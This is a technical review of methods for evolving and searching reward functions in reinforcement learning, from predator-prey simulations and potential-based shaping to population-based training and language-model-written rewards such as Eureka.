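More food for the prey mostly benefited the predators. Between the scarcest and richest food supplies, the average number of predators rose from 18.5 to 25.4, while the number of prey fell from 375 to 342. Scarce food made more prey averse to company, presumably because neighbours compete for it. With the richest supply, most prey evolved a liking for predators. But extinctions were so common that this result comes from only 5 of 13 runs, and the rewards in the surviving populations may not be typical.

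Finally, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an agent that fell in. In all five surviving populations, agents evolved a positive reward for being near pitfalls, rather than a fear of them, and a negative reward for being near other agents. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, so approaching them was dangerous but worthwhile, and some agents survived three or four falls.

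Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting plays an important part in the evolution of fear. But they acknowledge that the pitfalls also differed from predators in being less deadly, never growing in number, and having food beside them. Pitfalls might well have produced fear, even without moving, if they had always killed and had no food nearby.

### Mothers that adjust the reward

In Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, new rewards arise only through random mutation. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), mothers also adjust the rewards they pass on, which is a faster way to change them. The agents, called Ents, have separate rewards for eating, reproducing, pain and four kinds of goods that they can exchange. An Ent inherits from its mother the sizes of these rewards and an expectation of how much of each it should have collected by a given age.

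When an Ent gives birth, it compares the total it has collected from each reward with the expected total. If it has collected more from coins than expected, for example, its child inherits a slightly higher reward for coins and a higher expectation. If it has collected less, the child inherits lower values for both. This Lamarckian scheme applies to every reward except the one for pain, which stays fixed.

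On its own, this rule could make an obsession with coins grow stronger with each generation. But Ents that spend their time on coins eat less and have fewer children, so most children are born to mothers with less interest in coins.

Bailey tested this with coins that had no use. The reward for picking one up started at 0.3, the same as the reward for eating. With fixed behaviour, populations survived at up to 30 new coins every ten seconds and always died out at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the supply gradually from 10 to more than 100. All 20 populations that kept learning from a fixed reward died out, although they lasted longer than populations that didn't learn. With adjustable rewards, 18 of 22 populations survived.

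In other versions, each item was a "vitamin", which added energy and made reproduction more likely, or a "poison", which did the opposite:

| Item | Populations that survived | Final reward for the item | Final reward for eating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Useless coins, slower increase | 8 of 10 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Useless coins, faster increase | 10 of 12 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Weak vitamins | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
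| Strong vitamins | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Weak poison | 9 of 12 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Strong poison | 0 of 12 | – | – |

The reward for vitamins rose to its maximum, while the reward for eating fell because vitamins also supplied energy. The reward for reproduction stayed close to its starting value of 1 in every surviving group. Strong poison killed the populations before their rewards could change enough.

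Ents could also acquire a reward for something new. Bailey trained a population without coins and gave it an almost zero reward for them. The reward stayed near zero when useless coins appeared, but climbed to the maximum when vitamins appeared instead.

Faster adaptation had limits. When the Ents' inherited bodies, including their size and lifespan, could also evolve, 9 of 12 populations survived the slower increase in coins, but none of 12 survived the faster one.

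Bailey doesn't use a fitness score, but picked the starting rewards by hand to keep a population alive, and they included a large reward for each birth. All the Ents also share one policy, so a lower coin reward in one Ent affects its behaviour only by changing the policy they all use. In Kanagawa and Doya's work, each agent learns its own policy from its own reward. Bailey's results therefore show how a whole population can revise its rewards, but are less informative about competition between individuals with different rewards.

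### A reward computed from shared genes

Abrantes and colleagues point out that the best reward keeps changing in a population of learners, because each agent's environment includes the others and changes as they learn. Kanagawa and Doya's results for predators fit this. In the two runs where prey were drawn to predators, the predators evolved almost no reward for approaching prey, perhaps because the prey came to them.

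Abrantes and colleagues respond by dropping the search for a reward. They calculate one from the genes that agents share:

kinship of two agents = (number of matching genes) / (total number of genes)

reward at each step = sum of the agent's kinship with every living agent, including itself

Suppose an agent has two living children that each share half its genes, and no other relatives. Its reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per step. When it dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of the copies of its genes in all later steps. If both children lived on indefinitely and the discount factor were 0.9, that final reward would be 10. An agent can therefore gain from helping its family even if it dies as a result. In practice, Abrantes and colleagues estimate the final reward from the value functions of the surviving relatives, rather than waiting to see what happens to them.

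One experiment used a grid world where five families compete for food and children are exact genetic copies of their parents. Behaviour went through four phases. Agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then gathered enough food to reproduce, and violence within families peaked. In the third phase, they recognized relatives and spared them, and average lifespan was highest. In the fourth phase, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. Lifespans fell, but the population grew.

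Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, which they used to evolve policies directly. Learning from the gene-based reward produced larger populations than CMA-ES did. When they put the best two families from each method into one world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. But they point out that CMA-ES wasn't designed for worlds where the opponents also change. The comparison included no agents with evolved rewards, so it can't show whether calculating a reward from genes works better than evolving one.

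The gene-based reward stays aligned with fitness however the other agents behave, because it counts surviving genes directly. Like other fitness-based rewards, it can give a learner too little guidance, and Abrantes and colleagues don't claim that it is the best reward for a given learner. They used a denser version for the run with the four phases and for a harder world with sexual reproduction, in the second case explicitly to speed up training. Calculating the reward also requires the genes of every living agent, which a simulator can supply but an animal could never observe.

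## How have shaping rewards been evolved for robots?

A robot that gets a reward only for reaching a battery may wander for a long time before it finds one, and then need many more trips to learn which of its early moves were good. Engineers often speed up this learning with a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress towards the goal. In *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, Elfwing (2007) traces the term to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and describes how trainers reward animals for completing one part of a complex behaviour after another, which is how pigs have learned to vacuum a floor.

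A poorly designed shaping reward can change what an agent learns to do. Elfwing cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for every move towards a target. They did not penalize moving away, so the cyclist learned to ride in tiny circles near the start.

### A reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of shaping reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward:

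F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the learner's discount factor. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three squares: the start, the middle and the battery. Reaching the battery brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. If γ is 0.9 and the squares have potentials of 0, 1 and 0, the shaping reward is 0.9 for stepping from the start to the middle and −1 for leaving the middle in either direction.

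| Route | Extra reward at each step | Discounted sum of extra rewards | Discounted battery reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Straight to the battery | 0.9, −1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 |
| Back to the start once, then to the battery | 0.9, −1, 0.9, −1 | 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.729 − 0.729 = 0 | 0.729 |
| Back and forth forever | 0.9, −1, 0.9, −1, … | 0 | 0 |

Each step's extra reward adds the new state's potential, multiplied by γ. The next step subtracts the same potential, also multiplied by γ because of discounting, so the two terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only the first state's potential remains, and every route from a state s gets an extra total of −Φ(s). From the middle square, for example, every route gets −1. Because this total is the same for all routes from a state, the extra rewards don't change which route is best.

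A plain bonus of 1 for each step from the start to the middle doesn't cancel out. It would make the direct route worth 1.9 and endless shuttling between the two worth about 5.3, so the robot would never go to the battery. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the world.

### What the guarantee costs

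A potential-based reward loses its influence as the agent learns, because adding it has the same effect as starting the learner's value estimates at Φ. Wiewiora proved this equivalence in 2003, and Elfwing cites it. It holds for learners that choose actions by comparing their estimates, as most do. Good starting estimates can help a robot find the battery sooner, but experience gradually replaces them.

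This kind of shaping therefore can't make up for a lasting limitation in the agent, such as being unable to tell two rooms apart. A fading reward would also have failed in the boxes experiment when food came late, because the agent needed to be rewarded for practising on empty boxes for 10,000 steps.

The theorem doesn't specify which potentials to use. The ideal potentials are the states' values under the best policy, which in the corridor are 0.9 for the start and 1 for the middle. With these, each correct step earns a total reward of 0 and stepping back from the middle to the start earns −0.19, so the robot finds out at once whether a move was right. But a designer who knew these values would have little need for learning, so Elfwing used evolution to search for useful potentials.

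### Evolving the reward and the learner together

In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (2008), Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and Christensen evolved potentials together with the learner's settings. Some genes defined the potential function, and others set the learning rate, discount factor, temperature and trace decay. The temperature controls how often the learner tries actions it doesn't currently rate best, and the trace decay controls how far back it spreads the credit for a reward.

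The first experiments used the mountain-car task, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The best evolved solution improved initial performance by a factor of more than 10 and reached a robust policy more than 60 times as fast. These figures combine the effects of the shaping reward and the learning settings, so they don't show how much each contributed.

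The evolved learning settings suggest that they worked together with the shaping reward. The temperature soon fell so low that agents almost always took the action they rated best, and the trace decay also became small. Both changes make sense if the shaping reward gives accurate feedback at every step, since the agent then has less need to explore or to pass credit back to earlier moves. A search that kept the settings fixed might have rejected a good reward because the learner explored too much to benefit from it.

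Elfwing and colleagues also evolved rewards and settings for a simulated foraging task, then transferred them to a real robot called the Cyber Rodent. It is 22 cm long and has two wheels, a camera and a magnetic jaw for picking up battery packs. The real robot's learning performance did not differ significantly from the simulated robot's.

Transferring a reward may be safer than transferring a finished policy, because the robot can still adjust its behaviour to the real floor and motors. But the researchers had designed the simulator to mimic this robot, so the result gives little evidence about transfer from a less accurate simulation.

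### Robots that mate

In embodied evolution, robots select one another through their encounters, without a central program to rank them. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007), robots "mated" by exchanging genes, and a robot with more energy was more likely to produce offspring from a mating. The study had few robots, so each one hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it.

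In simulation, this method performed about as well as standard selection by a central program. Across 20 simulated runs, populations that mated more often also evolved a smaller trace decay, which again suggests that better shaping rewards reduce the need to pass credit back. Two real robots then learned to forage and mate about as well as the simulated ones.

An earlier version of the system, described in Elfwing's thesis, evolved how agents chose between ready-made behaviours but did not evolve their rewards. The method of selection affected what evolved. Central selection for captured batteries produced agents that captured more batteries, while selection through mating produced agents that mated more.

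*Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) continued this work in simulation for 1,000 generations. Four robots hosted 20 agents each, and each agent controlled its robot for a total of just under five minutes. Of an agent's 51 genes, 42 defined its shaping rewards, 4 set its learning parameters, and 5 controlled when it switched between foraging and mating. Every agent had to learn both behaviours from scratch, and received a task reward of 1 for each energy source it captured and each successful mating.

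Agents that learned to mate faster had more offspring, on average roughly one more for each step (about a quarter of a second) they saved. Elfwing and Doya report that mating efficiency depended strongly on the evolved shaping rewards.

They also found that agents evolved different ways to balance food and mating. When both an energy source and another robot's tail-lamp were visible, "foragers" went for the energy, while "trackers" with enough energy waited for the other robot to turn around. Of the 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers and 9 of a mixture. In one mixed population they analysed in detail, the two types had equal numbers of offspring when about a quarter of the agents were foragers. Foragers did best when they were rare, because they relied on trackers to follow them.

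Elfwing and Doya identified foragers and trackers from the genes that control switching, not from the reward genes. The two types could behave differently even though they received task rewards for the same events, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's two lineages of prey had different rewards.

### When the evolved reward sets the aim

Potential-based shaping is not the usual choice in robotics. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests it on a running humanoid, notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee. Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, departed further from it. In their system, the robot tries to maximize the evolved reward, and the task rewards act only as constraints:

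maximize the average evolved reward, subject to: average task reward i ≥ Gᵢ for every i

Each Gᵢ is a minimum level that the designer sets. To train the robot under these constraints, the algorithm in Uchibe and Doya's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* estimates after each episode how a change in the policy would affect each average reward. If the policy is well within the limits, the algorithm changes it in the direction that most increases the main reward. If the policy has reached a limit, the algorithm removes the part of the change that would break that limit. If the policy has already broken a limit, the algorithm adds a correction.

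They tested this method without evolution in a world with three states, three actions, one main reward and three task rewards. Each task reward had to average at least 0. In one state, one action brought a main reward of 2 and task rewards of 1, −1 and 0. A learner that added up all the rewards got 2 for this action and learned to take it, which broke the limit on the second task reward. The constrained learner found the best policy within the limits. A simpler method that switched between rewards also kept to the limits, but did not maximize the main reward.

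In their evolution experiment, Uchibe and Doya put three Cyber Rodents in a 6 by 5 metre field with obstacles and many battery packs. The task rewards covered avoiding collisions, recharging and mating. The evolved reward depended on what a robot sensed, including any battery packs and other robots it saw. In the preliminary version, Uchibe and Doya (2007) allowed a robot to mate once it had satisfied some of the constraints, and used the robot's fitness to decide how mating would change the reward genes.

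The evolved rewards encouraged robots to approach both batteries and other robots. In the setting that Uchibe and Doya describe in most detail, all three robots had learned to forage after about 130 minutes. Without the constraints, a robot that maximized its evolved sensory reward just wandered around, so the reward wasn't a useful goal by itself. But this comparison can't show how much the evolved reward added, because it removed the constraints and kept the reward.

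Constraints also offer a weaker guarantee than potential-based shaping. They require only a minimum level of success at each task, so a robot that has collected enough batteries to meet that minimum has no reason to collect more unless the evolved reward encourages it.

The designer's choice of limits can therefore matter as much as the evolved reward. Uchibe and Doya showed this with a simulated robot arm that received its main reward for moving close to any of four objects. One object also brought a penalty, and another brought a task reward. With a limit of 0 on the task reward, the arm learned to avoid the harmful object. When they raised the limit to 0.5, the arm gradually stopped touching everything except the object with the task reward, although the main reward had not changed.

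### A reward for childhood

Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre divided a simulated robot's life into two phases. In childhood, the robot learns basic skills from evolved reward functions, which they call internal reinforcers. In adulthood, it uses these skills to solve several tasks, and only its success at those tasks counts as fitness. A reinforcer can therefore succeed by encouraging behaviour that is useless at the time, as long as the robot learns something it can use later. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, measured fitness over the whole life, so time spent practising could reduce it.

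The reinforcers have to respond to "salient events", or outcomes worth learning to bring about. In *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot* (2007), Schembri and colleagues let evolution find these events instead of having a designer list them. They used neural networks to handle continuous and noisy conditions. In *Evolving childhood's length and learning parameters in an intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning robot* (2007), they also let evolution set how long childhood lasts.

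*Evolution and Learning in an Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2007) compared different combinations of evolution and learning. Robots that used both did better than robots that used only one. Among the combined systems, those that evolved reinforcers for basic skills were more evolvable than those that evolved the skills directly.

This supports Ackley and Littman's suggestion that a useful goal is easier to find than useful behaviour. It is also a more direct test than theirs because it compares evolving a reward with evolving the behaviour that the reward would teach. But leaving childhood unscored favours the reinforcers, because mistakes a robot makes while learning a skill then don't lower its score.

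## How was reward search automated for deep reinforcement learning?

Singh and colleagues could test 54,000 rewards because their agents learned a small table of values and lived for at most 20,000 steps. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks of several layers. These networks can learn from camera images or laser readings, but they often need millions of steps. In 2018, Google researchers needed about 12 hours to train one simulated robot to navigate. At that speed, testing 54,000 rewards one after another would take about 74 years.

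Researchers therefore searched smaller spaces and trained many agents in parallel. Usually a designer wrote a fixed list of reward terms, such as speed or collisions, and the search chose only how much each term counted:

reward = (weight 1 × term 1) + (weight 2 × term 2) + …

With four to six terms, the search has only four to six numbers to choose. But it can't reward anything the designer left off the list of terms, whereas genetic programming can at least combine its inputs in new ways.

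### Robots that cross buildings

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to reach a nearby goal and, in a separate task, to follow a path marked by waypoints. The robot detected obstacles with a laser scanner. Fitness was whether the robot reached the goal in the first task, and the share of waypoints it reached in the second.

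The search had two stages, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. The first stage kept the neural networks fixed and looked for the reward weights with the highest fitness. The second stage kept the best reward and looked for the best sizes of the network layers. In this stage, agents could be scored by the reward they collected, since they all had the same reward function.

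Chiang and colleagues trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, for 5 million steps each. The first 100 had random reward weights, and the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES then proposed new weights based on the completed runs. Training the 1,000 agents took 12 days. These are the rewards it found:

| Event or measure | Reaching a goal | Following a path |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each step | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or next waypoint | −0.333 | −0.910 |
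| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Each metre from the closest obstacle | +0.671 | – |
| Being within 0.53 metres of an obstacle | – | −4.769 |
| Turning, per unit of speed | −0.153 | – |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 | – |

The two rewards penalise collisions very differently. In the first, the penalty for a collision equals that for being 0.36 metres farther from the goal for one step, while in the second it equals that for being 37.5 metres farther from the next waypoint. The small penalty may be enough in the first task because that reward also favours keeping away from obstacles at every step, so a low collision weight doesn't necessarily mean the robot will crash.

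Chiang and colleagues then tested the trained robots in simulations of three office buildings, which were 7 to 30 times as large as the training area:

| Measure | Reaching a goal | Following a path |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training score with search | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Training score without search | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Success in new buildings with search | 89% | 98.7% |
| Success in new buildings with hand-tuning | 86.5% | 88.3% |

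The search greatly improved training scores, but its advantage was smaller in new buildings, especially for reaching a goal. The paper's headline gains of 23% and 26% are over conventional planning methods, not hand-tuned rewards. Robots trained with hand-tuned rewards took longer routes because they alternated between driving forwards and backwards, and their scanner couldn't detect obstacles behind them.

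The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the search also chose the network sizes and, for path following, the spacing of the waypoints. Chiang and colleagues report that agents learned to follow paths well only once the search included the waypoint settings. The network sizes mattered too. The best path-following agent from the reward search alone showed signs of forgetting what it had learned as training continued, but the best agent from the second stage, which chose the network sizes, did not.

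Although the robots had trained only among fixed obstacles, they coped with up to 40 simulated pedestrians. A real Fetch robot then followed an 80-metre path three times without a collision. It also drove four times through a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than itself, and avoided a person playing with a dog. The only failures Chiang and colleagues saw involved objects below the scanner's view, such as people's feet. These trials show that the policies worked outside simulation, but they do not show that a hand-tuned policy would have done worse.

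### Four simulated bodies

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the same approach to four standard tasks. A four-legged Ant, a two-legged Walker and a Humanoid had to travel as far as possible, and a second humanoid had to stand up from the ground. Each reward had weights for achievement (speed or height), effort, impacts and staying alive, except that the Walker's had no impact term.

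Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time, each with its own reward weights. The first weights were random, and a Gaussian-process bandit chose the rest. This method uses finished runs to predict the scores of untried weights, then picks weights whose predicted scores are high or uncertain. They call the search evolutionary, but it doesn't mutate or recombine rewards.

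The experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns from the current policy's experience, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also reuses older experience. For comparison, the same search service tuned hyperparameters, the settings of the learning algorithm such as its learning rate and discount factor, while the standard reward stayed fixed.

Reward search outperformed hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks with SAC, but only on the Walker and Humanoid tasks with PPO. The largest gain was on the Humanoid task with SAC, where the distance score was 489% higher. Faust and colleagues conclude that reward search helps most on complex tasks. But the body's complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the standing task has as many inputs and controls as the Humanoid task, and reward search didn't outperform tuning there with PPO.

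The weights they found for the Humanoid depended on the learner:

| Reward term | Weight with SAC | Weight with PPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forward speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Effort | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impacts | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Staying alive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Relative to its weight on speed, the reward found with PPO penalizes impacts about 12 times as heavily as the one found with SAC. This fits the idea that the best reward depends on the learner, but two searches can also differ by chance. The low weight on staying alive is more consistent, at below 0.09 in all four Humanoid searches, including two that used the standard reward total as fitness.

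Faust and colleagues used that second kind of fitness to test whether designers still need to balance several aims by hand. Selecting for distance or height alone usually worked about as well as selecting for the standard total, and it produced the Humanoids that travelled farthest. A simple fitness measure was therefore often enough, although agents still needed a more complex reward to learn from. On the standing task, however, none of the agents selected for height stood up fully. One selected for the standard total did, but it kept falling over and standing up again.

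Faust and colleagues left the learning settings at their defaults while they searched for rewards. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) showed in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* that this can be a problem. In a simulated moon landing, they varied one reward weight and one learning setting together, with 100 values of each, and the best value of one often depended on the other. Elfwing and colleagues had evolved rewards and learning settings together in 2008, but for much simpler learners.

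Dierkes and colleagues then searched for rewards and learning settings at the same time. This clearly improved on the baselines in two of four environments, a humanoid and a robot arm that wipes a table, and gave competitive results in the other two. Their searches used the equivalent of 80 or 133 full training runs, because they gave most candidates short runs and trained only the promising ones for longer. They averaged each score over three random seeds and retrained the winners with ten new seeds.

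### Changing the reward during training

The searches so far train each agent from scratch with a fixed reward. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that changes settings while agents are still learning:

1. Start a population of agents with different random settings and train them in parallel.
2. After each agent has trained for a while, compare its performance with that of others.
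3. If it is doing badly, replace its network weights and settings with copies of a better agent's.
4. Randomly change some of the copied settings.
5. Continue training from the copied network weights.

The whole search takes about as long as one training run if there are enough computers to train the population in parallel. It also produces a schedule of settings instead of one fixed choice.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small problem. A learner adjusts two numbers, x and y, which both start at 0.9. The true score is 1.2 − x² − y², which is highest when both are 0. But the learner is given only 1.2 − ax² − by², where a and b are settings that work much like reward weights. If a is 1 and b is 0, the learner brings x to 0 but leaves y at 0.9, and the true score stops at 0.39. Swapping the settings gives the same score. A learner that uses one pair of settings and then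 the other brings both numbers to 0 and reaches 1.2.

The method is Lamarckian, meaning that agents inherit what their predecessors learned. A successful agent's skill may therefore come from rewards that its lineage no longer uses, and an agent trained from scratch on the final reward might learn very little.

The method is also greedy, as Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge. It favours whatever works best when agents are compared, so it can discard a reward that would produce better results later. In the boxes experiment with late food, for example, a comparison at step 5,000 would have shown no meals under any reward.

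### Capture the flag

Evolved rewards suit games in which only the final result matters. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only the images a player would see and made 4,500 decisions per game.

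The reward had a weight for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. Thirty agents played with and against one another, each learning from its own weights. Population-based training selected agents by their estimated chance of winning. A losing agent copied a better one's policy, reward and learning settings, and each copied number then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

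This rule could change the size of a reward but not its sign, because it only multiplied weights by 0.8 or 1.2, and the designers had made all the weights positive for good events and negative for bad ones. The agents in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, by contrast, could evolve to like or dislike the same thing.

The reward weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later, this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end of training.

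Jaderberg and colleagues tested simpler versions of their system to see what each part contributed. An agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. An agent that played against copies of itself, with the game's standard points as its reward, did learn, but its skill levelled off below that of strong human players, whom the full system beat.

Their clearest comparison replaced the standard points with evolved rewards and kept the rest of the population-based training the same. They report one result in a simplified game without opponents, which the agents hadn't practised:

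| Agent | Flags per game |
|---|---:|
| Plays against itself, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards and a network with two time scales | 37 |

Evolved rewards added nine flags, and the change to the network added another 14. The nine-flag gain may not come entirely from evolution, because the standard points give nothing for seven of the 13 events, including every bad one, while the evolved rewards started with a weight on all 13. Training a population with fixed random weights would show how much the extra events helped by themselves.

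### Rewards for other agents' success

In capture the flag, a reward that helps an agent win also helps its team. But selection can work against the group when agents gain by letting others do the work. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so players who pick too quickly destroy the supply.

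Each agent received the game's own reward plus an evolved one. A small neural network computed the evolved reward from the apples and penalties that all five players had recently received, so it could reward or penalize an agent for another player's success. The population had 50 agents, and population-based training also copied policies between them.

A simplified example shows why the choice of partners matters. Suppose an agent that cleans gives up 10 apples it could have picked and adds 6 apples to every player's harvest, including its own. Whatever the others do, an agent gains 4 apples by not cleaning. But if all five members of a group clean, each ends up with 20 more apples than if none did. Selection therefore favours rewards that discourage cleaning if groups form at random, but rewards that encourage it if cleaners play only with other cleaners.

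Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements:

| Matching | Evolved reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No net reward in Cleanup, about 400 apples in Harvest |
| Random | Separate for each agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | Same as random matching without an evolved reward |
| By cooperativeness | Separate for each agent | Very good in both games |
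| Random | Shared by all five players | Equally good in both games |

Neither matching cooperative agents with one another nor evolving separate rewards was enough on its own. The matching also needed a measure of cooperation, which Wang and colleagues chose themselves. In Cleanup, they used the time an agent had spent cleaning in the previous game.

Sharing a reward network removes the need for such a measure. In each game, all five players used one reward network from a separate population, so no player could gain from having a more selfish reward than its partners. Selection scored that network by the group's total. However, this moves the designers' influence from the matching to the fitness score, which directly measures the good of the group. Selection on individual success alone didn't produce the same result.

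The best shared rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the network's two main weights fell close to zero, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, possibly because agents also had to discourage overpicking. A hand-designed reward based on dislike of inequality had already performed about as well, so evolution's benefit was that nobody had to work out the right balance for each game.

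### Searching without named events

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) presents a general method meant to avoid any list of meaningful events. The method can mutate the reward at any time step. This allows an enormous number of rewards, so the experiment used a much simpler version in Pong, a two-player game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball.

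The researchers divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the agent's paddle. Each reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each region, and the agent received the value for the region the ball was in. This gave eight possible reward functions, which the researchers tested for three goals: winning points, losing points and keeping the ball in play. After every million steps of training, they dropped the worst reward function for each goal and added new ones until they had tried all eight.

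| Reward given when the ball is | Points won | Points lost | Average length of play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Behind the opponent | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| Behind the opponent or between the paddles | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| Between the paddles | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| Anywhere (never any reward) | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| Random movement, for comparison | 64 | 981 | 96 |

The numbers are averages over eight tests during training. The search selected the first, second and fourth rewards for winning, cooperating and losing, respectively. Muszyński and colleagues consider the choice for cooperation surprising because it also rewards scoring against the opponent, but its average was almost the same as that of the simpler reward in the third row. The choice for losing gives no reward, so training did not encourage the agent to return the ball.

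The experiment tested only eight candidates, so it provides little evidence about whether the method could search the huge space it was designed for. It does show that dropping rewards early is risky. With the reward for getting the ball behind the opponent, the agent won 312 points in the first test, 141 in the next and 505 in the last. A similar reward based directly on the score led to the highest average number of points won, but Muszyński and colleagues calculate that the search would have dropped it before the final round 39% of the time.

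### After weight search

Several newer methods also change rewards or settings during training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the reward weights of walking robots as they learn. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) and *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) extend the population method.

Language models can write new reward terms as well as adjust the weights of old ones, and they now write rewards for tasks such as robot navigation. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) let the language model Claude run most of a project to teach a simulated four-legged robot to cross rough ground. A human set the broad direction, and Claude chose and launched more than 70 experiments, far fewer than the 1,000 training runs in the Google searches.

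Claude copied four reward terms from publicly available code, including one for moving diagonally opposite legs together. It first set some penalties so high that the robots collapsed immediately, then reduced them. It also traced repeated simulator crashes to terrain with boxes and steps, which changing the reward weights could not have fixed. In the best run, the robot's speed differed from the commanded speed by 0.263 on average, and 97% of attempts lasted until the time limit.

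Khandelwal and Gupta also report that the average reward rose about 16-fold, from 7–10 in early runs to 116 in a later one. This increase is hard to interpret because Claude had changed the reward function and the terrain between those runs, and the early runs used a different kind of policy.

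## What changes when language models write the reward variants?

Genetic programming edits rewards at random, and many of the edits make them worse. In the earlier thirst example, deleting one multiplication sign taught the agent not to drink. Weight search avoids such accidents but can't add a term that the designer left out. A language model can write new terms, and its edits usually make sense for the task. Before it writes code, it reads a description of the task, the names of the simulator's variables and the training results of earlier rewards.

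When a language model writes the reward variants, the rest of the outer loop can stay the same. The main methods differ mostly in which earlier rewards they give the language model when it writes new ones.

### One round of Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. It used OpenAI's GPT-4, and one round went like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible. It also receives the part of the simulator's code that computes what the robot observes, but not the existing human-written reward.
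2. It writes 16 reward functions independently. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term.
3. The learning algorithm PPO trains one robot on each reward function that runs without errors.
4. The search scores the robots by fitness and picks the best reward.
5. GPT-4 receives this reward again, with its fitness and the value of each term at regular points during training, and writes 16 new versions.

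A search lasted five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, which makes 400 candidate rewards.

The term values in step 5 help because a fitness score can't show which part of a reward is at fault. The instructions tell GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or delete any term that hardly changes during training, and to start again if the success rate stays near zero. When Ma and colleagues left out the term values, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

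In one search, the humanoid's reward had a tracking term that stayed at 0, so GPT-4 deleted it and added a term for torso height. In the next round, the height term stayed close to 3.3 while the speed term climbed from about 1 to 204. GPT-4 then replaced e^speed with e^(speed/5) and e^height with e^(height/10). At the speeds the robot had reached, an extra unit of speed had added roughly 60 times as much reward as an extra unit of height, and the new formulas reduced that ratio to about 5. GPT-4 also added a penalty for effort. Fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37, although the example can't show which of these changes helped.

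Eureka's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Feedback mattered as well as the number of attempts, since two rounds of 16 rewards did better than 32 rewards written in a single round without feedback.

Eureka could also start from a human-written reward. On a task where two hands pour water from a kettle, one round of changes raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

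### A single parent

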